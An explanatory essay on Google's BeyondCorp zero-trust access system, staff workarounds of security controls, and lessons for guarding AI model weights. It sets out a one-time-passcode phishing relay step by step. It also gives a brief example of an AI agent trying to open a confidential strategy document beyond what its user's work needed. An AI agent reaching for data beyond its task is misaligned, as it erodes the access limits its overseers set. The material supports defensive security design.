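# Zero-trust access and hardware security keys: why Google's staff kept them, and what they can do for access to AI model weights

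## Why staff get round security controls, and what Google set out to replace

Between about 2011 and 2023, Google changed how its staff reach the company's internal systems. It stopped trusting computers merely because they were on the office network and moved to BeyondCorp, a system that allows or refuses each request based on the user and device behind it. BeyondCorp is an early example of zero trust, a design in which every request needs its own proof of identity and its own permission, regardless of network location. Google also replaced the short codes that staff typed after their passwords with security keys, small hardware devices that prove their owner's presence by signing a challenge with a private key they do not reveal.

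Both controls are strict, yet they stayed in use at a company full of engineers who had the skill to defeat them. People who want strong security elsewhere often cite them as controls that staff accepted. The reasons they lasted matter to companies that build advanced AI models, because these companies have to guard model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Some employees and programs need privileged weight access, meaning permission to read, copy or move the weights or to change the systems that guard them. A control does not protect the weights if the people with this access quietly avoid it.

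Much of the evidence about Google comes from the company itself, which also sells zero-trust products through Google Cloud. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026), written by two Google security executives, looks back on BeyondCorp inside the company as a success that did not make it less agile. The account may be accurate, but Google would probably have published fewer papers about a failed rollout.

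### What a rule costs the person who follows it

A workaround is an unapproved way of getting work done that avoids a security control. Angela Sasse, a computer scientist at University College London, collected examples in the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*. Some staff used mouse-jiggling gadgets and toy dipping birds to stop their screens from locking. Others copied restricted documents and emailed them around. A British railway company printed a glossy brochure that showed its passwords on a whiteboard.

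An exception also departs from the rule, but it is approved and recorded, ideally with an owner and an end date. The security team therefore knows about it and can withdraw it.

Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, disputed security departments' long-held view that staff work around controls out of carelessness. They gathered 139 answers to a web questionnaire, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down in some form, and the other half left the question blank, so the true share may be higher. One man said he had to write his password down because he had to change it every month. Many people numbered theirs (name1, name2, name3), which satisfied the rule but made the passwords easier to guess. The technology company required individual passwords for work that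 people did in teams, which its staff thought made no sense. Adams and Sasse argued that people in that position disclose their passwords to colleagues and may come to regard every password rule as pointless. Staff at the construction firm, who could see the threats for themselves, took exemplary care of their own passwords.

Those are self-reports from a small sample. Still, they shifted attention from what is wrong with staff to the burden that security rules place on them. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) described that burden in economic terms in *The Compliance Budget*. They interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations and concluded that people weigh the costs and benefits of complying, both for themselves and, as they see it, for the organisation. People comply up to a threshold, beyond which compliance wanes. Beautement and colleagues call this limited willingness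 the compliance budget, and argue that managers should plan its use as they would plan spending.

In Sasse's account, employees have a limited budget of patience for security tasks. The perceived load accumulates across tasks, and it matters more than the time a manager could measure. Her examples include 30 minutes a day of logging in and two hours a month of updating passwords. An employee who did both would lose about twelve hours in a month of twenty working days. A sensible new control can therefore fail because older, less sensible ones have already used up people's patience. Removing a daily chore should likewise leave employees with more patience for the next rule. *Comply or die is dead*, which draws on a larger set of interviews with 126 employees, similarly traces non-compliance to a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

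In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that users who reject security advice are mostly right to do so, judged by their own interests. If a measure lowers a user's yearly chance of falling victim by Δp, and a victim suffers harm H, the measure is worth Δp × H a year to the average user. Every user spends effort on the measure every day, but only the few who would have become victims benefit. When a year of that effort outweighs Δp × H, following the advice does more harm than good.

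In his example, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The expected loss is six minutes per user per year, so a defence that takes more than about one second a day uses more time than it saves. If an employer facing the same attack makes each employee fetch and type a code once a day, and this takes fifteen seconds, each employee spends 55 minutes on codes over 220 working days. That time avoids an expected loss of six minutes, or less if the codes don't stop every attack.

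But Herley was writing about consumers, whose banks usually repay what a thief takes. At work the employer bears most of the harm. This makes the control a worse trade for the employee, who gets little of the benefit, and possibly a much better one for the employer. In a firm of 10,000 people the fifteen seconds add up to roughly 9,200 hours a year, which a company might gladly accept to prevent the theft of its source code. So an employee can reasonably resent the control while her employer reasonably insists on it. The employer can make the control easier for her to use, or it can leave her no choice about using it.

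University College London researchers qualified the economic account in *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), published on the blog Bentham's Gaze. They wrote that people settle for a choice that seems good enough and do not calculate fully. Herley himself described the calculation as implicit, and he conceded that nobody knows the victimisation rate for most attacks. The model is better for explaining why a workforce gradually stops following a rule than for predicting what one engineer will do.

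### The office network and the passcode

Google used to have the usual arrangement, a privileged network, which is an internal network that gives a computer access to services merely because the computer is connected to it. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) explains that employees in the office reached services directly, while those at home or in a café first had to start a VPN (virtual private network), an encrypted connection that places a remote computer inside the internal network. Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams considered the VPN tolerable on laptops but less acceptable on phones and tablets. Location was also a poor basis for granting access, since some contractors worked in the office but needed only a few of the internal systems.

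The security weakness arises because a firewall inspects traffic as it crosses the boundary from outside. If an employee opens an infected file on an office laptop, the attacker's commands run on a machine that is already past the firewall. From there the attacker can try every service that accepts connections from the office network. Some will still require a password, but the attacker can collect passwords on the first laptop, use them to get into a second machine, and collect more there. Ward and Beyer (2014) wrote in *BeyondCorp*, the first of Google's papers on the system, that once someone breaches the perimeter, the privileged intranet is relatively easy to reach. The VPN extended that perimeter to every place where staff worked, so a laptop infected at home could carry the infection inside. According to Tishbi and colleagues, vulnerable and compromised devices regularly came inside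 the perimeter.

The second old arrangement was a password followed by a one-time passcode, a short code that is valid once and that the user reads from a phone or a small token. A thief who has only the password cannot sign in, and a code from yesterday is worthless. A code from ten seconds ago is another matter. An attacker can relay it:

1. The attacker registers a web address that resembles the company's and puts a copy of its sign-in page there.
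2. An employee receives a message with a link to the copy, follows it, and types a username and password.
3. The attacker's server immediately enters both on the real site.
4. The real site requests a passcode, so the false page displays the same request.
5. The employee types the code, and the attacker's server submits it to the real site before it expires.
6. The real site accepts the sign-in and returns a session token, the data a browser holds so that its user need not sign in again at each request. The attacker now has that token.

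The relay works because nothing in the code depends on the address of the page where the employee typed it. Passcodes thus added a little effort to every sign-in and still left staff the hardest part, noticing a wrong address, as the only remaining defence. Herley estimated that checking addresses to avoid phishing takes a minute a day, or 365 minutes a year, against an expected loss to phishing of 2.22 minutes.

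Attackers could also get past one-time tokens. *Domains Used in RSA Attack Taunted U.S* (Krebs on Security, 2011) rated the tokens better than passwords alone, "but not by much", because thieves who controlled a victim's PC were already altering what the browser displayed and emptying bank accounts that had token protection. The article followed a break-in at RSA, the maker of a widely used token called SecurID. The intruders stole the secret keys that generate the tokens' codes, when tens of millions of people used the tokens, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, adds that industry links the group behind the RSA theft to an earlier attack on Google.

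### Operation Aurora

That attack was Operation Aurora. In *A new approach to China* (2010), Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote that in mid-December 2009 Google had detected a sophisticated attack from China on its corporate infrastructure. The attackers had stolen intellectual property from Google and had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Drummond believed that they mainly wanted to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They appeared to have reached two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details but no message text. Google also found that outsiders were routinely getting into the accounts of dozens of other rights advocates, most likely through phishing or malware, without breaching Google.

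The attackers first got in through a flaw in the Internet Explorer browser, The Washington Times (2010) reported. Google declined to provide details of the attack, and Drummond's post does not explain how the intruders then reached the intellectual property. Aurora is consistent with attackers compromising one machine and moving through a network that trusted it, but the published evidence does not show the route they took.

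An undated web page about BeyondCorp, *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, states that Google began the project in response to Aurora. The page names no author and refers to Google in the third person. Tishbi and colleagues, who worked at the company, do not mention the attack. They date the rethink to 2011 and put productivity first, since more people were working outside the office and the VPN got in their way. They then give security reasons, including compromised devices and the company's growing use of outside cloud services. The two accounts are compatible, and Drummond wrote in 2010 that Google had already used what it learned from the attack to make architectural improvements. Aurora probably made the work more urgent. But the project's stated mission was to let every employee work from untrusted networks without a VPN, so from the start it also offered staff a way to avoid a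 chore.

### Five candidate explanations

Google changed several things together, and any of them might account for the result.

1. The new control took less effort than the old one. On the compliance-budget account this could be enough by itself. Strong controls that add work should then fare badly at other firms.
2. The server enforced the control, so no side route stayed open. A dipping bird beats a screen lock because any movement of the mouse will do. If the server refuses every request that lacks the right proof, an engineer gains nothing by being clever with her own laptop, and it matters less whether she likes the rule.
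3. Service owners and security teams bore the cost of change. Tishbi and colleagues wanted a migration that employees would hardly notice, and their team included advocates for employees and for the helpdesk. Somebody still had to do the work, and firms that pass it on to ordinary staff should see more resistance.
4. Approved exceptions absorbed work that did not fit. Tishbi and colleagues advise other companies to expect to review, grant and manage exceptions, at least early on. Without them, the people with the oddest jobs would have had the best reasons to build workarounds.
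5. Google had unusual advantages. It makes its own browser and employs a great many engineers, and the project had the backing of senior management early and several years to get the basics right. If this explanation carries most of the weight, other organisations can learn rather little from the example.

Google's history alone is not enough to separate the effects of these conditions, because the company put them all in place at roughly the same time. Firms that had only some of the conditions make a better test.

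Security for model weights has to be planned around the worst case, because a thief needs to copy them only once and the developer cannot get the copy back. Herley complained that security people argue from the worst case while users live with the average one, and he had a point about consumer passwords, where losses are mostly small and a bank can reimburse them. But a control that nearly everyone follows nearly all the time may be good enough for email and still fail to protect weights. The people with privileged access to weights also include engineers who could build a way around a control in an afternoon, and whose work gives them reasons to want one.

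*Beyond Zero* (2026), a Google paper, lists assumptions behind BeyondCorp that no longer suffice now that AI agents act on behalf of staff: that a human is asking for access, that actions happen at human speed, and that the application is the right boundary for trust. The idea of a compliance budget also came from interviews with people. A program does not get tired of typing codes, so making a control pleasant to use does not make the program comply with it, and the control has to be enforced instead.

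## How BeyondCorp decides whether to grant access

Google's staff reach internal web applications through a gateway called the access proxy, which applies the access rules to each request. The checks are the same whether an engineer is in a café or at an office desk. Laptops in the office join what Ward and Beyer call an unprivileged network, which provides only an internet connection and a few basic services, such as the one that keeps a laptop's settings up to date. Staff in the office must go through the proxy for anything else.

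### One request from a café

Suppose the engineer wants to open the tool Google's staff use to review source code changes, an example from Ward and Beyer. She first has to get online. Many cafés show a sign-in page before they let anyone use the Wi-Fi, and that page blocks a small file her browser needs to route company traffic through the proxy. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes a BeyondCorp extension for Chrome that detects this problem by requesting a web page that always returns the same empty reply. If anything else comes back, the extension displays a message saying that the problem is common in airports and hotels, and that she should switch to a direct connection until she has signed in to the Wi-Fi.

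Her request then goes through these steps:

1. The browser looks up the name of the code review tool. Google lists its internal applications in the public directory of internet names (DNS), so anyone can look them up, but the names lead to the access proxy and not to the applications.
2. The browser opens an encrypted connection to the proxy and presents the laptop's device certificate, a digital credential that identifies this particular machine.
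3. The proxy finds no current sign-in for the engineer and redirects her to a central sign-in page. She supplies her password and a second proof of identity (in later years, a security key), and the sign-in system issues a short-lived token.
4. The browser returns to the proxy with the token. The proxy can now identify both the engineer and the laptop.
5. The access control engine, the software that evaluates the rules, looks up the policy for the code review tool. It checks that she belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is one that Google manages and is in good standing, and that she and the laptop each have a sufficient level of trust.
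6. If every check passes, the proxy forwards the request to the application. If any check fails, the proxy refuses it.
7. The proxy writes a log entry, which identifies the user and the device and holds the details an investigator would need to reconstruct the decision.

The policy check runs again at every request. If Google withdraws the laptop's access while she is reading a page, her next click fails.

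*BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes two precautions for traffic between the proxy and the application. The proxy removes the engineer's credential before forwarding her request, so the application cannot reuse it to send its own requests through the proxy. The proxy and the application also prove their identities to each other, so the application can tell whether a request has been checked. The check runs on servers that the engineer does not administer, so she cannot skip it by installing software on her laptop, even if she has full control of the laptop.

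Some rules apply across the company, such as one that bars low-tier devices from submitting source code. Others apply to a single application, such as one that lets vendors in a certain group use it. The engine checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches, so earlier rules override later ones. Google once used this to deal with a newly discovered flaw in plugins that came with Chrome. It added a high-priority rule that sent anyone with an out-of-date browser to a page of update instructions, so employees who had been ignoring the update could not work until they installed it. The rule was in force across the company within 30 minutes, and Cittadini and colleagues report that the number of vulnerable browsers fell very quickly.

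The proxy leaves finer decisions to the applications, such as whether an engineer may change a particular record. Remote desktop software, which lets staff control one computer from another, becomes sluggish if all its traffic goes through the proxy, so the proxy checks only the start of each session.

### What Google records about each device

These checks depend on a database called the device inventory, which Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016) describe in *Design to Deployment at Google*. By 2016 it drew on over 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. Software automatically collects some of the data, including the operating system version, the installed programs and the result of the last security scan. IT staff enter other facts by hand, such as who owns the device.

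The sources do not all identify a device the same way. The purchasing records may list a laptop by its serial number, the encryption records by its hard drive's serial number, and the network records by its network card's address. The inventory has to match all three records to the same laptop, and a repair that replaces the hard drive can break that match.

A program called the Trust Inferer reads the combined record and assigns the device a trust tier, the highest level of access it may have. Each resource, such as an application, database or laboratory network, has a minimum tier. To reach a high tier, a laptop might have to encrypt its disk, run Google's management software, install the latest security patches and have consistent records across the data sources. This last condition probably helps detect tampering by staff as well as errors. Much of the data comes from software on the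 laptop, and an engineer with full control of the machine could in principle make that software report a patch that isn't installed. It would be harder to falsify the data consistently across every source, since some of them, such as vulnerability scanners, examine the laptop from outside.

The Trust Inferer reassesses a device's tier when a record changes or the device stops reporting, so the tier is usually set before the user requests access. A new tier typically reaches the gateways in less than a second, although a change can take several minutes to register if the inventory has to poll the source for it. Google can also block devices before they request access, as it did with those that might be vulnerable to Stagefright, a flaw in Android.

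The access proxy is the gateway for web applications. Google also has other gateways, including the servers that accept SSH connections, which engineers use to control remote machines, and the equipment that admits computers to the office network. They all take the device's record into account, so a laptop that loses its standing can also be put on a quarantine network when it next connects in the office. Connections between servers inside Google's data centres do not necessarily rely on BeyondCorp.

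The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later published a general description of this kind of design, Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), which has become the usual reference. NIST also separates the component that decides on a request from the one that enforces the decision.

Google began with four tiers so that a sensitive system could offer some of its functions to less trusted devices, according to Ladenheim and King (2019) in a later post in the series *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*. Employees could not work out which tier they needed for the systems they used, so Google dropped one of the middle tiers and kept three for the vast majority of devices: Untrusted, Basic Access and Highly-Privileged Access. Three tiers were less precise, but Ladenheim and King describe the reduction in confusion as "key to a successful adoption".

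### Why the certificate is not enough

Google first used a simpler system, giving certificates only to trustworthy devices and admitting any device that had one. But a laptop that deserved its certificate in January might be missing a critical patch by March. If Google renewed certificates once a year, a new security requirement could take a year to reach every device, while daily renewal would create constant work for staff or the helpdesk. And when a laptop fell slightly behind, Google could only revoke its certificate, which cut off all access.

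Google therefore uses the certificate only to identify the machine. The proxy uses it to look up the machine's record, which determines the tier. Because the certificate doesn't identify the user, a thief who opens a stolen laptop still has to sign in as its owner, unless the owner's session is still active.

The inventory also offers some protection against copied certificates. If a certificate turns up on a second machine, the other identifiers do not match, and the Trust Inferer lowers the tier. A secure chip in the laptop makes copying much harder because it holds the private key that the laptop needs to prove the certificate is its own. Cittadini and colleagues argue that Google would keep control even if an attacker obtained the key Google uses to issue certificates. The attacker could produce new certificates, but the inventory would have no record that made them trustworthy.

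### One laptop in four conditions

Write T(d) for the tier of a device d, and M(r) for the minimum tier of a resource r. A user u gets access when all three of these conditions hold:

- T(d) ≥ M(r)
- u has authorisation for r
- every real-time condition on the request is met

Osborn and colleagues give two examples of real-time conditions, which the Trust Inferer cannot evaluate in advance. The policy may require a new two-factor sign-in, or restrict requests from network addresses with a known history of attacks.

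Because all three conditions have to hold, strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. A senior engineer with every permission gets no further on a neglected laptop than a new colleague would. Suppose that the code review tool requires the top tier and a staff directory only the middle one. The engineer keeps the same job, password and permissions throughout, and only the condition of her laptop changes:

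| Condition of the laptop | Highest tier | Code review | Staff directory | Repair services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully patched | Top | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing a minor patch | Middle | No | Yes | Yes |
| Missing a critical patch | Lowest | No | No | Yes |
| Reported stolen | None | No | No | No |

The example follows the one in Osborn and colleagues. Even a top-tier device may have a few business days to install the latest update before it drops a tier. After that, the engineer loses the code review tool but can still look up a colleague. If a critical patch is missing, her laptop can reach only the services that repair it, so she can fix the problem herself. Under the old certificate system, Google would have had to either ignore the missing minor patch or block her access entirely.

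Theft is harder to handle, because the laptop keeps its tier until somebody reports the loss. A fully patched laptop can also carry malicious software that the antivirus has missed, and requests from that software would pass all three conditions if the engineer had already signed in. The rule establishes that a known user and a healthy-looking device are behind a request, but it can't establish whether the user intended the request or had a legitimate reason for it.

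### More access brings more interruptions

Google checks more often that the user is present on devices that can reach more sensitive data. Osborn and colleagues state that the more Google trusts a device, the sooner its credentials expire. Credentials that give access to source code or financial records are worth more to a thief, so it makes sense for them to expire sooner.

Google therefore interrupts an employee least when her device has only the tier her work requires. Security teams usually have to ask people to give up access they do not need without offering anything in return. Under BeyondCorp, employees can choose a lower tier themselves, and those who do sign in less often and, according to Ladenheim and King, also get more control over how they set up their devices. The design thus uses less of people's compliance budget where there is less to protect.

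By 2019, however, Google's internal services required the highest tier by default, according to the last post in the same series (Gonçalves and O'Malley, 2019). An employee needs a top-tier device to use even a harmless service, unless the team that owns it has asked for a lower tier. Being able to choose a tier is therefore of little use to someone who depends on several services that keep the default.

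The tiers also do not reduce interruptions for the people whose work is most sensitive. An engineer who handled model weights every day would need the top tier and would face the most interruptions. Google would have to find a way other than the tiers to make each interruption short.

### When the record is wrong

A system that relies on records can lock out honest people because of a typing error. Osborn and colleagues found that such errors were common. Staff mistyped serial numbers when shipments arrived, manufacturers made mistakes, and repair shops moved parts between machines. Sometimes one record combined data from two laptops, and someone had to inspect the hardware to separate it. Mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could shut hundreds or even thousands of employees out of applications they needed.

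Bugs in the rules can do the same damage faster. Google was able to act against vulnerable browsers in half an hour, and a badly written rule could strip trust from good laptops across the company just as quickly. Google tries to catch such rules before they take effect. Dashboards show how many people a new rule would affect over 30 days, and engineers can test it on a small part of the fleet. They also run made-up device records through the system to check that each gets the expected tier. A grace period lets a device break a rule for a set time without losing access, and a pop-up warns its owner before the time runs out. Staff whose work requires an old system can get an exception.

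The proxy is another point of failure. Every request depends on the central BeyondCorp services, and Google (2019) acknowledged that productivity suffers if they degrade. Google put its reliability engineers in charge of them, as it does for its public products. Gonçalves and O'Malley treat reliability partly as a defence against workarounds, which seems right. An engineer who cannot reach a tool during an outage has as much reason to look for another way in as one who dislikes the rules, and her colleagues would probably be more sympathetic.

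A severe failure could also lock out the people who need to repair it, so Google built repair routes that do not depend on the proxy. A very small group of maintainers can restore the inventory from a log of past changes and alter the access policy in an emergency. Gonçalves and O'Malley expect that some privileged networks will probably always be necessary to maintain the network and provide access during outages. If such a system guarded model weights, the maintainers would count as having privileged weight access even if they never opened a weights file, because they could change the system that checks everyone else.

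### Explaining a refusal

An employee who is correctly refused access can lose as much time as one refused by mistake if she cannot find out why. The cause may be her group memberships, her laptop's patches, an expired exception or a conflict between two databases. Osborn and colleagues conceded that "why was my access denied?" had become harder to answer as exceptions accumulated. Even an experienced engineer might need to search internal systems for several minutes to explain one refusal.

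Escobedo and colleagues describe a portal that Google built to explain refusals automatically. When the proxy refuses a request, the error page shows a button that leads to the portal. Within seconds, the portal replays the request, traces the decision through the systems that contributed to it, and explains the cause in plain language. If an engineer isn't in a required group, she sees the group's name and a link to request membership. If her laptop is the problem, she sees what to repair. She can also use the portal without having been refused, for example to check her laptop before a trip.

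The explanations have to leave some things out because anyone on the internet can reach the access proxy, and an attacker could learn from a detailed error page which rule blocked access and what was wrong with a stolen account or device. Google therefore keeps the portal separate from the proxy and varies the detail by user and device. In extreme cases the portal only directs the user to the helpdesk, whose staff verify her identity and look up the cause. Osborn and colleagues mention that if the system has assessed a user's laptop incorrectly but she still has a trusted phone, it can send the diagnosis to the phone, which is more convenient.

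Google justified the portal by the volume of refusals. In 2017 the proxy returned about 12 million HTTP 403 pages a day, the response a web server gives when it refuses a request. Employees can't have noticed all of these refusals, because spread over 100,000 people they would come to 120 each per day, too many for any company to work. A single web page can send dozens of requests without the user's knowledge, a program with an expired credential may retry all night, and strangers' probes can add to the count because the proxy is public. Escobedo and colleagues do not separate people from programs, so the figure is strong evidence of the need for automation but almost no evidence of how staff felt.

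They also write that BeyondCorp is completely invisible to the vast majority of users. That may well be true when nothing goes wrong, but they worked on the system and offer no survey to support the claim. Their own account describes problems in cafés and with home printers, which employees could not reach until they turned the extension off.

### From applications to single actions

The system in these papers mostly decides who may use an application and from which device. *Beyond Zero* sets out Google's plan to also make access decisions for each action and each piece of data. In one of its examples, an employee prompts an AI agent that is allowed to read sales reports, and the agent tries to open a confidential strategy document. The user, the agent and the machine all have valid credentials, so BeyondCorp allows the request. The new system would also take into account that the employee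 works on regional sales accounts and that only the strategy and finance teams normally open the document. The employee would have to confirm that he intended the agent's request, and then get approval from the team that owns the data.

The comparison is slightly unfair to BeyondCorp. Cittadini and colleagues always expected applications behind the proxy to set finer permissions, and a permission on the document itself could have stopped the agent. *Beyond Zero* argues that such permissions are too coarse and too static for a large company whose agents make requests far faster than people do.

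The biggest change for users is that the new access control engine can issue a challenge, while the older one can only allow or refuse access. A user might be asked to touch a security key, write a reason, take a selfie or get a manager's approval. Fixed rules still set the minimum requirements, and AI models add risk assessments. If these models work well, staff might be interrupted less often than before. *Beyond Zero* suggests that somebody who turns up at the usual time and place might not need to touch her key until her behaviour changes.

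There is little evidence yet that they work well. *Beyond Zero* presents a design and reports no measurements. Adkins and Ramamoorthy wrote in July 2026 that early prototypes and deployments inside Google were improving the detection of access abuse, but they gave no figures and didn't say how often the system challenges honest staff.

Honest staff change projects, cover for absent colleagues and read outside their field, all of which could look like an intruder using stolen credentials. The system can withdraw some or all of a suspected intruder's access, and in the vast majority of cases it would do so without human review. An engineer whose laptop lacks a patch can install it and carry on, but if a model has classified her behaviour as suspicious, she may have to wait until the security team has interviewed her and her manager.

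## Moving Google's staff off the privileged network

The access proxy could not protect servers from a laptop that could reach them directly, and for years the laptops in Google's offices could. Google had to move each laptop off the privileged network without stopping its owner's work. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company did this for most of its staff. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) gives a less flattering account of what happened to the staff whom that effort left behind. Google employees who worked on BeyondCorp wrote both papers.

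### A second network beside the old one

Google considered removing the old network's privileges gradually, by blocking direct access to one server after another. Peck and colleagues decided against this because it would have been hard to coordinate and more likely to disrupt people's work. Instead, they built the unprivileged network beside the old one, gave it its final rules from the start and moved laptops to it in stages. Moving a laptop affected only its owner, rather than everyone who used a particular server, so Google could start with the people least likely to have trouble.

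Google first needed a way for its office network to identify each laptop. It put a certificate on every device and adopted 802.1x, a standard under which a device identifies itself when it connects and a central server assigns it to a network. At first the server only calculated the assignments, and engineers compared them with the existing arrangement. Once the differences were few enough, they let the server take control. The work took years, but afterwards Google could move a laptop to a different network by changing a policy in software.

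### Finding out what would break

Google began by logging a sample of the traffic passing through its corporate routers. The sample revealed programs that would fail on the new network because they connected directly to servers without adequate authentication or encryption. Many workstations, for example, kept their users' files on shared file servers whose protocol did not support strong encryption. Early on, Google started moving those files to local disks with automatic backup, and replacing other shared folders with Google Drive or similar tools. The sample also revealed unauthorised traffic. *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (Saltonstall, 2017) adds that the migration uncovered services Google had thought were long defunct.

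A sample can show which programs a company depends on but easily miss what one employee does once a week, so Google installed a simulator on users' devices. It converted the new network's actual rules into rules for the laptop's firewall, then logged any traffic they would have blocked. The laptop stayed on the old network, and everything on it kept working. Each log entry recorded the laptop's address, which identified the user, and the server's address, which identified the service that needed fixing.

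Suppose an accountant's laptop connects directly to a database every Thursday. The simulator logs the connection, so Google knows that she is not ready to move and that the database needs a new route. A colleague uses only web applications that are already behind the access proxy. The simulator logs no such connections from his laptop, so an automatic process can move it to the new network straight away. When the database's owner provides a compliant route, the accountant and everyone else who was waiting only for that database can move too.

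The simulator also had a second mode that blocked the traffic. Staff could use it to test their own work under the new rules, and they could turn it off much faster than the network team could reassign a laptop. Peck and colleagues write that without this feature they would not have been confident enough to move devices nearly as fast. For permanent enforcement, they relied on the network equipment, where users and hackers could not tamper with the rules.

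This approach was cautious but flawed. A new laptop had no history to analyse, so Google put it on the privileged network. People on that network could also keep building tools that depended on it, which created more work for the migration team. Once Google had fixed the most widely used services, it stopped requiring evidence that a user would be fine before moving her. It went from site to site and assigned every device to the unprivileged network, except those of people whose jobs required an application that nobody had fixed yet.

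The order mattered because a broken tool, like an outage, gives people a strong reason to build a workaround. An engineer who loses access to a server on the morning of a deadline might relay her connection through a colleague's machine that is still on the old network. She may well keep using this workaround after the deadline, since it works and nobody on the security team knows about it. If Google had switched the default first, thousands of people could have faced the same problem on the same day. Most of them avoided it because Google found and fixed the common failures before the switch.

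Simulation could not catch everything. In GCP Podcast's *BeyondCorp with Robert Sadowski*, Max Saltonstall, a Google employee who helped write several of the BeyondCorp papers, described checking which services a person had used over the past month or two, which would often miss a task done once a year. Google trained technicians at local sites to help employees who got stuck and to pass difficult cases to the project's experts. Before a move, Google emailed each user the timeline and the likely effects on their work, and users with an urgent deadline could postpone the date on a web page. Google ran the first pilot close to the project team's offices and left riskier work and distant sites for later.

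Google also promoted the project with laptop stickers and articles posted around the offices, but these probably helped less than the option to postpone.

### What Google's figures measure

Peck and colleagues report that the automatic process moved over 50% of the fleet within a year. That year began when the process started running, after Google had spent years on the certificates, the network equipment and the proxy. The process was also designed to take the easiest devices first. The result is therefore not evidence that another company could move half its laptops within a year of deciding to try.

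BeyondCorp's share of the issues that Google's support organisation handled fell from 0.8% at first to 0.3% by 2017. The improvement is larger than it looks, because the number of people on the new network was growing at the same time. But Peck and colleagues do not publish the total number of issues, and the share may also have fallen because people had more trouble with other things.

They also say BeyondCorp caused 30% fewer support issues than similar large internal IT changes. They do not name those changes or explain how they allowed for differences in size.

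These figures don't include workarounds. An employee who has found one has no reason to call the support desk, so a rise in workarounds could make the numbers look better. Employees with exceptions also had little to report, since their laptops were still on the old network. The figures are still decent evidence that the migration did not cause widespread breakage. Saltonstall recalled on the GCP Podcast that Google had wanted to avoid 50,000 people walking up to the service desk because they could not file their expenses, which it evidently did. Most staff therefore lacked the most obvious motive for a workaround, but nobody has published a count of how many built one anyway.

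### Taking away the VPN

The VPN was the other way into the internal network, and staff were used to it. Most remote work no longer needed it, because web applications were already behind the access proxy. Peck and colleagues regard this as a large saving. They roughly estimate that the gain in productivity easily outweighed the cost of implementing BeyondCorp, but do not show the calculation.

New employees nevertheless kept asking for a VPN, because they had needed one in previous jobs. The designers had assumed that people would open their laptops at home and notice that everything worked. Escobedo and colleagues admit that this was a mistake. Google added a short demonstration to its orientation for new staff, which left out the technical explanation and showed them the green icon that meant they were connected. It then made VPN access something that lapsed unless the employee used it:

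1. A new employee does not receive VPN access. If she wants it, she has to request it through a web page, which reminds her that remote access already works and suggests that she try it first.
2. If she requests the VPN anyway, software analyses which services she reaches through it.
3. If she goes 45 days without using any service that requires the VPN, she receives an email. It explains that her access will expire in 30 days unless she uses one.
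4. Google sends another notice seven days before the deadline and then removes her access.

An employee who never needed the VPN loses it after about 75 days, with no effort on her part and no need for a manager to argue with her. Basing the decision on use was sensible, because almost anyone asked whether they might need a VPN someday can think of a reason to say yes.

She could easily get around this by occasionally opening one service that requires the VPN. More seriously, the process removes only users who don't need the VPN, and the rest have to wait until somebody rebuilds the services they depend on. Escobedo and colleagues expected Google to be able to shut the VPN down entirely one day. Saltonstall wrote in a 2017 post, which also promoted a Google Cloud product, that the company had already "moved away from our corporate VPN", although he described BeyondCorp as a work in progress.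 Some staff were still using the VPN six years later.

### Who had to do the fixing

Web applications were easier to migrate than the desktop programs Google used from other companies, many of which needed a direct connection to a file server or a licence server. For the difficult programs, engineers built an encrypted tunnel that checked the user and the device, then allowed traffic only to the services the program needed. Peck and colleagues write that each problematic program needed its own diagnosis and fix. Some users had to change their habits, for instance by running a script before connecting.

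A few essential services could not work on the unprivileged network. Google temporarily opened the network to the specific servers they used, but only if there was a concrete plan for a compliant replacement. According to the 2019 post in the series that Tishbi and colleagues edited, owners whose services did not fit the default rules had to define strict access groups, eliminate risky ways of working, or both, before Google would migrate the services. An owner who wanted to open a service to less trusted devices had to work out a solution with security engineers.

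Google mostly put the pressure to adapt on service owners rather than users, though none of these papers states this as a principle. This can save time overall. Suppose that adapting an application takes its owner 120 hours, and that without the change 2,000 users would each lose a minute a day. Together the users would lose 33 hours a day, so within four days the change would save more time than it took. It also doesn't use up any of the users' compliance budget. But the owner has other work to do and gets little of the benefit, so somebody senior has to insist on the change.

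In *Building a Healthy Fleet*, Google engineers King, Janosko and colleagues (2018) discuss exceptions to the security rules for laptops and other devices. They advise companies to decide early what justifies an exception, how long it may last and who will review it. They conclude that if people renew an exception forever, the control is not working and the company should redesign it. They also recommend that a company introducing a new rule excuse the devices that already break it but hold every new device to it, so that the excused group cannot grow.

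Google's staff could grant themselves some device exceptions and needed approval for others, according to the post on devices in the series that Tishbi and colleagues edited. A third kind of exception changed the device's trust level, so an employee could have her unusual setting but might lose access to the more sensitive systems for as long as she kept it.

### The staff who stayed behind

The exceptions to the network migration seem to have lacked most of these safeguards. Gonçalves and colleagues report that Google let people stay on the privileged network if the simulator had shown that their work would fail elsewhere. The exceptions were meant to be temporary and covered work that the company could not simply stop, including parts of its financial operations and physical security. Some of the programs involved had many users but no official support inside Google, and had worked only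 because the old network gave everyone broad access.

Google had too many employees to approve each exception by hand, so it listed the work known to be incompatible with the new network. Full-time employees could grant themselves an exception by choosing from the list, but temporary workers and vendors had to apply through a manager. Support teams could ask for new categories for new kinds of work, so the list kept growing.

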